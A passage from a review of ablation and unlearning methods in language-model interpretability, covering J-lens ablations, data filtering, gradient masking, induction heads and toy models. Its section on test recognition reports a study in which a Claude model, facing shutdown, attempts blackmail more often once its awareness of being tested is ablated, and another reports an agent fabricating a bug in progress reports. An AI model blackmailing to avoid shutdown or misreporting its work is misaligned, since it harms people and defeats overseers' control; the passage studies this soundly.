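Steering along A works in both directions, but the fine-tuned model doesn't need A, because B is enough. Adding A shows that it can cause the behaviour in a working model, possibly through a dormant path like the ones Makelov and colleagues found. It doesn't show that A is sufficient in the sense used for circuits, because the rest of the model is still running.

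This may not matter much to someone who only wants to control a model. Kadem and Zheng reasonably count the suppression of toxic outputs by intervening on attention heads as proof that interpretability has practical uses. But showing that emergent misalignment depends on the toxic persona feature would require ablating it in the fine-tuned models, preferably together with the other nine features, since any of them might make up for its loss.

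### Ablating the J-space

The study by Gurnee and colleagues does use ablation, on Anthropic's Claude models. It starts from a way of finding directions that the researchers call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer $\ell$, they compute how a small change in the residual stream there affects the stream at the last layer, and average the result:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

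Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and the average runs over 1,000 passages of text and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns vectors into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at that position or later.

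The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding together non-negative multiples of a few of these vectors, usually at most 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues compare it to the global workspace, a proposed hub in the brain. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when this hub makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the study, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of exchanges with one of its authors. The study was still changing at the time, partly in response to their queries.

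The researchers ablated the J-space by removing the stream's projection onto each of the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position, over a band of layers. They left out the vectors for words that the intact model ranked among its ten most likely next tokens, because removing those might have deleted the answer itself. Ablating the widest band of layers cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from near perfect to near zero on questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It changed the model's predictions on ordinary text far less.

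In tests on fourteen tasks, the model did about as well as before at multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out, finding answers in a passage, and judging sentiment or grammar. It did much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, trivia, translation, sonnets, simple ciphers and the two-step questions. Its performance on school maths fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the written working holding intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to carry.

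Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work puts this more strongly. It describes a model that "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions", and it lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't need the J-space. This is too neat. Trivia is largely factual recall, and it suffered. Exam questions aren't obviously a lower-order function, and they didn't. The ablation also removed ten vectors at a position where about 25 are typically active, so it didn't remove the whole J-space. And the spared tasks mostly ask the model to choose or copy an answer, while most of the damaged ones ask it to compose one, which may account for part of the split. (It can't account for the two-step questions, whose answers are a word long.)

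Other experiments in the study avoid this problem by keeping the information fixed and changing the task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, then replaced the "Spanish" vector with the "French" one while it processed the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held across eight passages.

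An ablation showed a similar split between naming a country and avoiding it. The model read a sentence that implied a country, such as one mentioning croissants and the Louvre for France, and had either to name that country or to name a different one. The test covered 63 items of this kind. Ablating the "France" vector in the earlier layers where the J-space is active left naming almost unchanged, but made the model fail to avoid France about five times as often. Disturbing another country's vector by the same amount raised the failures only slightly, so the early vector seems to help the model hold an answer back. Ablating the "France" vector in later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions, as expected if the vector there simply prepares the model to say the word.

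### Removing signs that the model recognises a test

Chat models sometimes recognise that they are in a safety test, and their good behaviour may then be weak evidence of how they would act in a real situation. Gurnee and colleagues tried to remove this recognition. In their scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and that he is having an affair. Early in the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional".

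The researchers compiled 28 words and word fragments, such as "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", and ablated their J-lens vectors at every token position. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the ablation.

| | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Model states in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the ablation made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of all thirteen attempts falling on the ablated side would be about 1 in 10,000. The 180 trials used only six prompts, so they are not independent, but the effect is probably real. It is also modest, since the model didn't attempt blackmail in 93% of the ablated runs. It mostly gave ethical reasons for not doing so, so recognising a test can't be the only thing that keeps it from blackmail.

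The fall from 71% to 3% is weaker evidence than it looks. J-lens vectors are, by construction, the directions that make a model say particular words, so ablating the one for "fictional" should make the model say "fictional" less often even if it still registers that the story is made up. Suppressing the words could also affect the blackmail, because the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and a thought left out of that reasoning can't influence the text that follows.

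General damage could also explain the result. The test compared ablated runs with intact ones, so it doesn't show what removing 28 equally active but unrelated words would do. Some of the words on the list, such as "hypoth" and "fals", look useful for careful reasoning of any sort. Gurnee and colleagues also picked the words from J-lens readings on the same six prompts they used for the test.

Experimenters can also leave the model intact and rewrite a test so that it reads like real use. When researchers did this for eleven sets of test prompts, a J-lens measure of test-awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 fell on all eleven, and significantly on eight. Comparing the model's conduct on the two versions would test whether test-awareness affects that conduct, without the risk of damaging the model.

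Another experiment in the study has a better control. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short ethical reflections when someone interrupts a task and asks for them, then tested it without asking for any. In each of 27 transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one, and the model had to write a progress report. A grader scored the reports from 0 (admits the fabrication) to 1 (presents the bug as real).

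| | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| With 176 ethics-related J-lens vectors ablated | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The ablation undid most of the improvement and left the untrained model unchanged, whereas general damage to honesty would have affected the untrained model too. The untrained model is an imperfect control, because the vectors for the listed words became more active through the training, so ablating them in the untrained model removes less. On a second test, where the model plays roles with hidden deceptive instructions, ablating 63 such vectors raised the trained model's deception score from 0.05 to 0.23. It also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so over half of the trained model's increase may be unrelated to what the training added.

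### Claims about the model's own experience

Reports of experience are the hardest case, because there is no agreed way to check whether a model feels what it says it feels. With other conduct, a grader can check whether the model recommended a crime or admitted planting a bug.

Gurnee and colleagues applied their J-space ablation, over a narrower band of layers, while Claude models described their stream of consciousness. The models stayed fluent but wrote about themselves in a flat, mechanical way, and a score for experiential language dropped sharply. Control disturbances of the same size left the score near its normal level. In another test, the researchers disabled the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space content between token positions. This reproduced about a third of the drop, while disabling random heads in the same layers did almost nothing.

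The ablation removed a way of writing about experience in general, including the model's own, so the result is not specifically about the models' view of themselves. The same flattening appeared when a model described a stranger opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. It also appeared when the model wrote stories, although their overall quality fell only a little.

Berg and colleagues (2025) reported a contrary result in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They steered features related to deception and role-play in LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and asked it about its experience. With the features suppressed, the model claimed to have experience almost every time, in short statements like "Yes. I am here. Now." With the features amplified, it mostly denied having experience and described itself as a program.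 The difference between the two conditions had a z-score of 8.06.

Several explanations fit this result, and they make different predictions. The most tempting is that the model is lying when it denies having experience, and that suppressing deception makes it tell the truth.

| Explanation | What else one would expect |
|---|---|
| The usual denial is dishonest, and suppression removes the dishonesty | Greater accuracy on unrelated questions with known answers, and claims that change when the model's internal states change |
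| Chat training taught the model to issue denials, and the features support that habit | Fewer trained disclaimers on other subjects, and a smaller effect in a model without chat training |
| Suppression makes the model agree more | "Yes" to "Do you lack experience?" as well |
| Suppression makes the model write as an ordinary human speaker | Claims to have a body, a childhood and plans for dinner |
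| Suppression favours vivid language about experience | More vivid descriptions of other people's experience too |
| Any large disturbance does this | The same result from random directions of matched size |

The last of these looks unlikely, because suppression and amplification pushed the answers in opposite directions. The others all remain possible, and more than one could be true. Berg and colleagues describe the denials under amplification as typical of a model's alignment training, which fits the trained-habit explanation at least as well as the dishonesty one.

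Better accuracy on other questions would give the dishonesty explanation only some support. A model can learn from its training text that Paris is the capital of France, but not whether that particular model has experiences, so removing a tendency to lie wouldn't give it an answer it never had. The argument also depends heavily on the label "deception" being accurate. A feature that is active in text about lying may also be active for pretence, fiction or talk of machines imitating people, and suppressing any of those could plausibly change how a chatbot describes itself.

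Since Berg and colleagues steered the features, the table of readings A and B applies here too. Strong suppression may have pushed the features below any level they normally take, in which case the result doesn't show that the ordinary denials depend on them. Setting the features to their average on neutral questions would be a fairer test. Asking each question in both its positive and its negative form would take even less work, and would show how much of the effect is just a tendency to say yes.

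## Removing a capability instead of a part

Researchers can remove a capability instead of a part, such as knowledge of virology, and test which behaviours disappear with it. They can do this before training, by filtering out the text that teaches the capability, or during training, by confining the capability to weights that they later delete. They can also alter a finished model, which takes by far the least compute but leaves the most doubt about whether the capability is gone.

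### Filtering grammar out of the training text

English allows phrases like "a beautiful five days", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether a model could learn this pattern without reading an example of it. They trained small transformers from scratch on a 100-million-word corpus, some with the 2,448 examples they had detected and others with those examples replaced by more text from the rest of the corpus.

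The models then had to score a correct phrase above four corrupted versions of it, such as "a five beautiful days". Models trained on the full corpus did this about 70% of the time, and models trained without the examples did it 47% of the time. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent even though they all involve the same correct phrase. The 47% score is well above both figures. Examples that were missed when the corpus was filtered probably don't explain this score, because planting 300 examples of an ungrammatical variant in the corpus hardly changed the results.

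Misra and Mahowald removed related text too, to find out what the models had learned the pattern from. Phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "6 months is a long time" also treat a plural as a single unit, and models trained without them gave the correct phrases clearly lower scores. Removing a larger amount of random text lowered the scores less. Removing the related text mattered much less when the corpus still contained the original examples. So each source of evidence can partly make up for the loss of the other, like the two parts in the "or" case.

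Patil and colleagues (2024), who call this method filtered corpus training, also found signs that models generalise from indirect evidence. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found no consistent effect from removing the direct evidence for several grammatical patterns. It also points out that filtering changes the overall makeup of the corpus. Removing complex questions, for example, leaves a simpler corpus that may be easier to learn from, which could hide the harm done by losing the questions.

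### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, applied the method to knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed any document with at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. They repeated some of the remaining text for the models trained on filtered data, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

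Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, which has four options per question. To measure the loss more accurately, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at chance on it. The filtered models showed no apparent loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

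The filtered models also did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They had lost the stored facts but could still understand and use information about the subject when it was provided. A researcher who ran only the closed-book test might have reported that the models could no longer answer such questions at all.

### Confining a capability to chosen weights

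Filtering works badly when some of the relevant text escapes the filter. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, is meant to cope with this. In ordinary training, the software computes a gradient for every weight, which shows how the model's error would change if that weight changed, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the training example:

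$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $L$ is the error, $v$ is a node in the network's computation, and the sum runs over the nodes $u$ that $v$ feeds directly. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. An $\alpha$ of 0 stops the example from affecting anything behind that connection. This changes what the model learns from its predictions during training, but not the predictions themselves.

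Cloud and colleagues used this to confine virology to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the deletion on its own was not specific to virology. After they fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general text and up to 20 steps on two virology examples, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on general text and 0.18 above it on virology. The gap on virology was nearly as large when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

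The general damage probably arose because the rest of the model had never run without those neurons. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme, developed a version that deals with this problem, called selective gradient masking. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the target capability. In their larger model, this was 1 head out of 32 and 64 neurons out of 4,096.
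2. They sort the training examples into target, non-target and unlabelled.
3. On a target example, the whole model makes the prediction and the software computes every gradient. It then sets the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change.
4. On a non-target example, the software sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its prediction. The other weights learn to manage without them, and the reserved weights don't change.
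5. On an unlabelled example, training proceeds as usual and all the weights can change.
6. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Step 4 makes the final ablation cleaner than most, because training has already fitted the later layers to the zeros.

Step 5 matters because the unlabelled text includes any target examples that the labelling missed. Once the reserved weights help predict the target text, the model tends to use them on the missed examples too, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model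 trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish text had leaked into the other weights. Leakage was smaller in larger models, but the 64-million-parameter model was the largest they tested for this.

Shilov and colleagues also used masking to remove biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with a model trained without biology articles (the weak filter) and one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment (the strict filter). The masked model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. On the three neighbouring subjects, its loss fell between theirs. On general subjects it did slightly worse than an unfiltered model, a difference equivalent to about 5% of the training compute. All these results are prediction losses, which the researchers caution may not reflect performance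 on actual tasks.

### Pruning a trained model

Selective pruning needs no special training. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used it to remove the ability to write code. They scored each neuron $n$ by how active it is on code compared with general text:

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{\text{mean } |a_n| \text{ on code}}{\text{mean } |a_n| \text{ on general text} + \epsilon}$$

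where $a_n$ is the neuron's activation and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. They set the top-scoring 2% of MLP neurons to zero, scored the rest again in case backups had taken over, and repeated the process. This is ordinary zero ablation, except that the researcher chooses the capability first and keeps removing neurons until it has gone.

In OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, accuracy at predicting the next token fell by about 35% on code when it fell by 5% on general text. When the drop on code reached 80%, the drop on general text was 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, as one would expect if the model uses much of the same machinery for different programming languages. Pochinkov and Schoots did not test whether retraining would restore the ability, because of the cost.

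Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this on small models fine-tuned to pick out names in text. In DistilBERT, a model of 66 million parameters, they zeroed the half of the neurons most strongly associated with place names. The model's score for finding names of all kinds fell from 0.937 to 0.034 (1 would be perfect), then recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. The model now represented places in earlier layers than before, often in neurons that had responded to similar words.

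Removing half the neurons is a drastic change, and a control on another model, DistilGPT2, casts doubt on whether it mattered which neurons were removed. Removing the neurons associated with places lowered the score from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it more, from 0.443 to 0.219.

### Suppression and relearning

Other unlearning methods fine-tune the finished model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), for example, trains a model until its activations on the unwanted text are corrupted. If this scrambles the activations in one layer but leaves the weights that hold the facts almost untouched, a little more training could unscramble that layer and bring back all the facts at once. A model that never had the facts would have to learn each of them, so fast recovery suggests that unlearning suppressed the capability without removing it.

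A model trained on filtered text provides a standard for judging whether relearning is fast. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other text until each predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did.

| How they had removed biology | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
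| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The model unlearned with RMU recovered about seven times faster than the strictly filtered one, so RMU had evidently left much of the targeted knowledge in place. Slow recovery is harder to interpret, because a model that is worse at everything may also learn more slowly. The masked model did start with a higher loss on general text. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with weakly filtered models stopped early to match its general loss, the difference disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning.

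By the same standard, the recovery in DistilBERT is ambiguous. The original fine-tuning took three passes through the data and the recovery took two, so the model may have largely relearned the task. A model that had never learned to find names would have been a useful comparison.

Retraining on unrelated text gives better evidence of suppression, since it shouldn't teach the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that also scrambles activations, quickly regained their knowledge of hazardous biology. (This is not the method in the 2023 paper *Circuit Breaking*.) The filtered models did not improve after the same training, so the text can't have supplied the knowledge. It must still have been in the weights of the circuit-broken models. The filtered models also substantially resisted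 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about hazardous biology.

### When a behaviour survives the loss of a capability

An invented example shows how much such experiments can establish. A model gets 95% of written sums like "23 + 14" right, and 70% of word problems like "Ana has 23 stamps and buys 14 more". To remove capability C, doing written sums, researchers filter all written sums out of the training text and train a new model from scratch. The new model gets 3% of the sums and 68% of the word problems right.

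They can conclude that a model of this design can learn to solve word problems without being able to do written sums. They can also conclude that filtering out sums is no way to stop a model from learning to solve word problems. But the result doesn't support several other conclusions that look similar:

- The original model solves word problems without using C. It may well use C, while the new model learned another route, such as counting on from the first number.
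- The two abilities depend on separate parts of the original model. The researchers never examined its parts.
- The new model can't add. It may add perfectly well and fail only when the numbers appear with a plus sign.

Researchers can use ablation to study the route the original model takes. If they can find the parts it needs for written sums, they can ablate those parts in that model and compare the results.

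| | Word problems survive the filtering | Word problems are lost after the filtering |
|---|---|---|
| They survive the ablation | The original can manage without those parts, perhaps because others compensate | The filter may have removed other text that the new model needed |
| They are lost after the ablation | The original relies on those parts, but training can find another route | The behaviour probably depends on C, unless both methods did wider damage |

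If the researchers had used unlearning instead of filtering, the model's continued ability to solve word problems would be even weaker evidence that it solves them without C. The model might still add the numbers internally and only fail to write down the answer when given a sum, in which case C would be suppressed but still in use.

With selective gradient masking, a behaviour may survive the removal partly because of how the model was trained. Step 4 trains the rest of the model to predict non-target text without the reserved weights, so if that text includes word problems, the model has already learned to solve them without those weights. The researchers also chose in advance where the capability would go, so its location in the masked model doesn't show where it would be in an ordinary model.

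## Small and simplified architectures

Some experiments are impossible on a large model simply because it has too many parts. Nobody can ablate every combination of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, but a transformer with a single layer of four heads has only 16 combinations. In a small enough network, researchers can also write the whole computation as a sum of terms and read what each term does from the weights. If the task has few possible inputs, they can test the network on all of them.

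The drawback of these networks is that nobody uses them outside research. Researchers hope to learn about large models from small ones, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka connect this hope to the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar features and circuits recur across models.

### Attention-only transformers

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. They also left biases and normalisation out of their equations. The only remaining non-linear step is computing the attention weights. If those weights are held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so the researchers could multiply the equations out into separate terms.

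A model with zero layers looks up the current token's vector and converts it straight into logits. No information moves between positions, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

With one layer, the logits at position $t$ are

$$\text{logits}_t = W_U W_E\, x_t + \sum_h \sum_{j \le t} A^h_{t,j}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ marks which token is at position $j$, $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, and $W_U$ turns vectors into logits. $A^h_{t,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$, and $W^h_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from there. The first term is the zero-layer model again. Each of the others links three tokens: an earlier one, the current one, and the one whose logit changes. Elhage and colleagues call these links skip-trigrams. "Keep … in" followed by "mind" is one.

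The equation also explains a mistake these models make. A head's attention depends on the earlier token and the current one, but what it adds to the logits depends only on the earlier token. If one head raises the logit for "mind" after "keep … in" and for "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the logit for "bay" after "keep … in". The researchers found many errors of this kind by reading the weights.

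With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of what one head adds to the logits has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a large database, where a person can know how it works without being able to keep all its contents in mind.

In a two-layer model, heads can also work in sequence. One possibility is that a second-layer head copies what a first-layer head has already moved, so that the pair acts as one extra head. With 12 heads in each layer there would be 144 such pairs. No pair has an activation of its own to set to zero, so Elhage and colleagues removed all the pairs together by running the model several times:

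1. They ran the model normally and saved every head's attention weights.
2. They ran it again with those weights forced, saved each head's output, and added zeros to the residual stream instead. This leaves only the term that involves no heads.
3. They ran it with the same attention weights, added the outputs saved in step 2, and saved the new outputs. The saved outputs came from heads that had read only the original token vectors, so this run includes every head acting alone but no pairs.
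4. They repeated step 3 with the newly saved outputs, which brings the pairs back.

The loss barely changed between steps 3 and 4, so the pairs of heads hardly mattered. The heads acting alone mattered much more, especially those in the second layer. But every run used the attention weights from the intact model. As Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, the ablation therefore couldn't detect the kind of cooperation that turned out to be important, in which first-layer heads help determine where second-layer heads attend.

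### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. After "Mrs Dursley … Mrs", it raises the logit of "Dursley". Two heads produce this behaviour:

1. At every position, a first-layer head attends to the previous token and records what it was. The stream at "Dursley" now contains the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. At the second "Mrs", a second-layer head looks for positions marked as coming after "Mrs". It finds "Dursley", copies it, and raises its logit.

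The second head is the induction head. A one-layer model can't do this, because it has no earlier head to record which token preceded "Dursley". It can copy "Dursley" only where "Dursley" is generally plausible. Induction heads don't depend on plausibility, and they worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, a kind of text the model had never encountered in training.

Elhage and colleagues first reported that the induction heads in their two-layer model used only one first-layer head. They later found a bug in the code for the diagram behind this claim. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic account still held, but the software bug had caused an error in an analysis whose mathematics was exact.

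Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then asked how much of in-context learning comes from induction heads. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. They studied 34 models, many at dozens of points during training, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads.

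In small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing the MLP blocks made this conclusion possible. Without them, in-context learning has to be a sum of contributions from heads, so ablating the heads accounts for it. In a model with MLP blocks it could also come from interactions between the two kinds of block, and an ablation then no longer shows a head's share. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

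| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large (up to 13 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the large models, the evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning came from timing, not ablations. During a short period early in training, every model with more than one layer formed induction heads, and its in-context learning jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Something else that formed at the same time, such as a general ability to use heads in sequence, could have caused the jump.

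To test the link in small models, they changed the architecture so that one head could do the work of two. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. They mixed each key with the one before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key at "Dursley" now contains some information about "Mrs" without using another head. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models hardly did, and two-layer models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that a shortage of induction heads limited the one-layer models, but it doesn't show that large models rely only on induction heads.

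Two results didn't fit. In a six-layer model with MLP blocks, ablating one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from ablating the others. The in-context learning score after the jump was also about 0.4 nats in every model, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Large models do predict better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the range the score covers.

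### Ablating induction heads in larger models

Researchers have since run the missing ablations on open models. They usually identify induction heads by behaviour, because the weights of a large model are too hard to read. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a model 1,000 common tokens followed by the same 1,000 again, and scores each head by

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{999}\sum_{t=1}^{999} a(1000+t \to t+1)$$

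where $a(p \to q)$ is the attention that the head gives from position $p$ to position $q$. With five tokens instead, the sequence would be A B C D E A B C D E. The second A is at position 6, so the formula counts its attention to position 2, where B followed the first A. A perfect induction head scores 1. For its control, the study draws random heads only from outside the 300 with the highest scores.

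*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. It compared removing the 1% or 3% of heads that scored highest on a similar measure with removing the same number of heads at random. In some tasks, unrelated words replaced the category names in the examples, so a model could learn what the labels meant only from the prompt.

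*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all the induction heads in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and tested them on predicting artificial token sequences. The two smaller models' performance fell to chance. The largest model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little or no damage in any of the models. Perhaps the largest model had another way to use the context, or had some weak induction heads that fell below the cut-off. Three models are too few to establish a trend with size.

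The answer also depends on what "in-context learning" means. It can mean that a model's loss falls over a long text, or that the model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues deliberately chose the first meaning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) measured both, and compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a summary of the task shown in the examples.

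Ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more, and ablating induction heads hurt the loss-based score more, as Yin and Steinhardt had observed in 2025. Apart from the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more damage early in a text, but that damage then levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. A score that compares the 500th token with the 50th therefore makes induction heads look more important. The study found this pattern in an ordinary model, in one that gained layers during training, and in one that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. With larger shares of the heads ablated, the last two models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did.

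Small models led researchers to induction heads, and ablation now directly supports the claim that larger models use them too. The stronger claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, looks wrong for few-shot learning but may still be right for the loss over long texts.

### Modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues kept the MLP block and simplified the task instead. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so they could examine the network's behaviour on every one.

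The network had learned to add by rotating. It represents each number $a$ by the sine and cosine of an angle, $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, the frequency. It then combines the two numbers using identities such as

$$\cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b) = \cos(\omega(a+b))$$

and gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit that depends on $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$. This is largest when $c$ is the right answer. Going past 113 completes a full turn, so the remainder needs no separate step.

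The same method works for 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With frequency 1, each unit is a turn of about 51.4 degrees. The left side of the identity is 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, which is the cosine of nine such turns and also of two. The logits are then:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
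| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone picks the right answer, but with a lead of only 0.38. Together they give it a lead of 1.60, because the wrong candidates that score close to the right answer are different for each frequency. Combining frequencies matters far more with 113 candidates, where any single frequency would put the right answer only 0.0015 ahead of its closest rival. The trained network used five key frequencies out of a possible 56.

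To test this account, Nanda and colleagues wrote the logits for all 12,769 questions as a sum of waves and deleted some of the waves. Deleting any one of the key frequencies raised the loss substantially. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the already tiny loss by about 70%, so the other waves were evidently leftover noise.

These deletions act on the network's output, so they show what the output consists of but not how the network computed it. The researchers therefore also replaced the activations of most MLP neurons with simple formulas, each using a single frequency. The loss rose by only a few per cent, which is much harder to explain if the account of the neurons is wrong.

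Nanda and colleagues then used the same ablations to study training. The network showed grokking, meaning that it got its training questions right early on but did badly on new questions until a sudden improvement much later. They tracked the loss on the training questions with the key frequencies removed. This loss began to rise long before performance on new questions improved, so the network was already coming to rely on the rotations while it still appeared only to have memorised its training questions. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers.

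All of this required a complete list of inputs and a task whose mathematics people already knew. The next section covers rival algorithms that later researchers have proposed for networks trained on modular addition.

### The toy model of superposition

In a language model, nobody knows in advance what the features are. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided the problem by inventing them. Their network receives a list of numbers $x$, each standing for one feature, compresses the list into fewer dimensions, and tries to reconstruct it:

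$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with some probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, weighted so that errors on some features count more than errors on others.

With five features and two dimensions, the network represented more features when they were sparser. When every feature was always active, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon.

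The reason is easiest to see with two equally important features and one dimension. The network can use the dimension for the first feature and always output the average for the second. Or it can share the dimension by storing $h = x_1 - x_2$, then decode a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second. Sharing causes no error when at most one feature is active. But if the values are 0.8 and 0.5, $h$ is 0.3 and the network reconstructs 0.3 and 0. When each feature is active with probability $p$, the expected error is $p/3 - p^2/4$ without sharing and $p^2/3$ with it.

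| Chance that a feature is active | Error without sharing | Error with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
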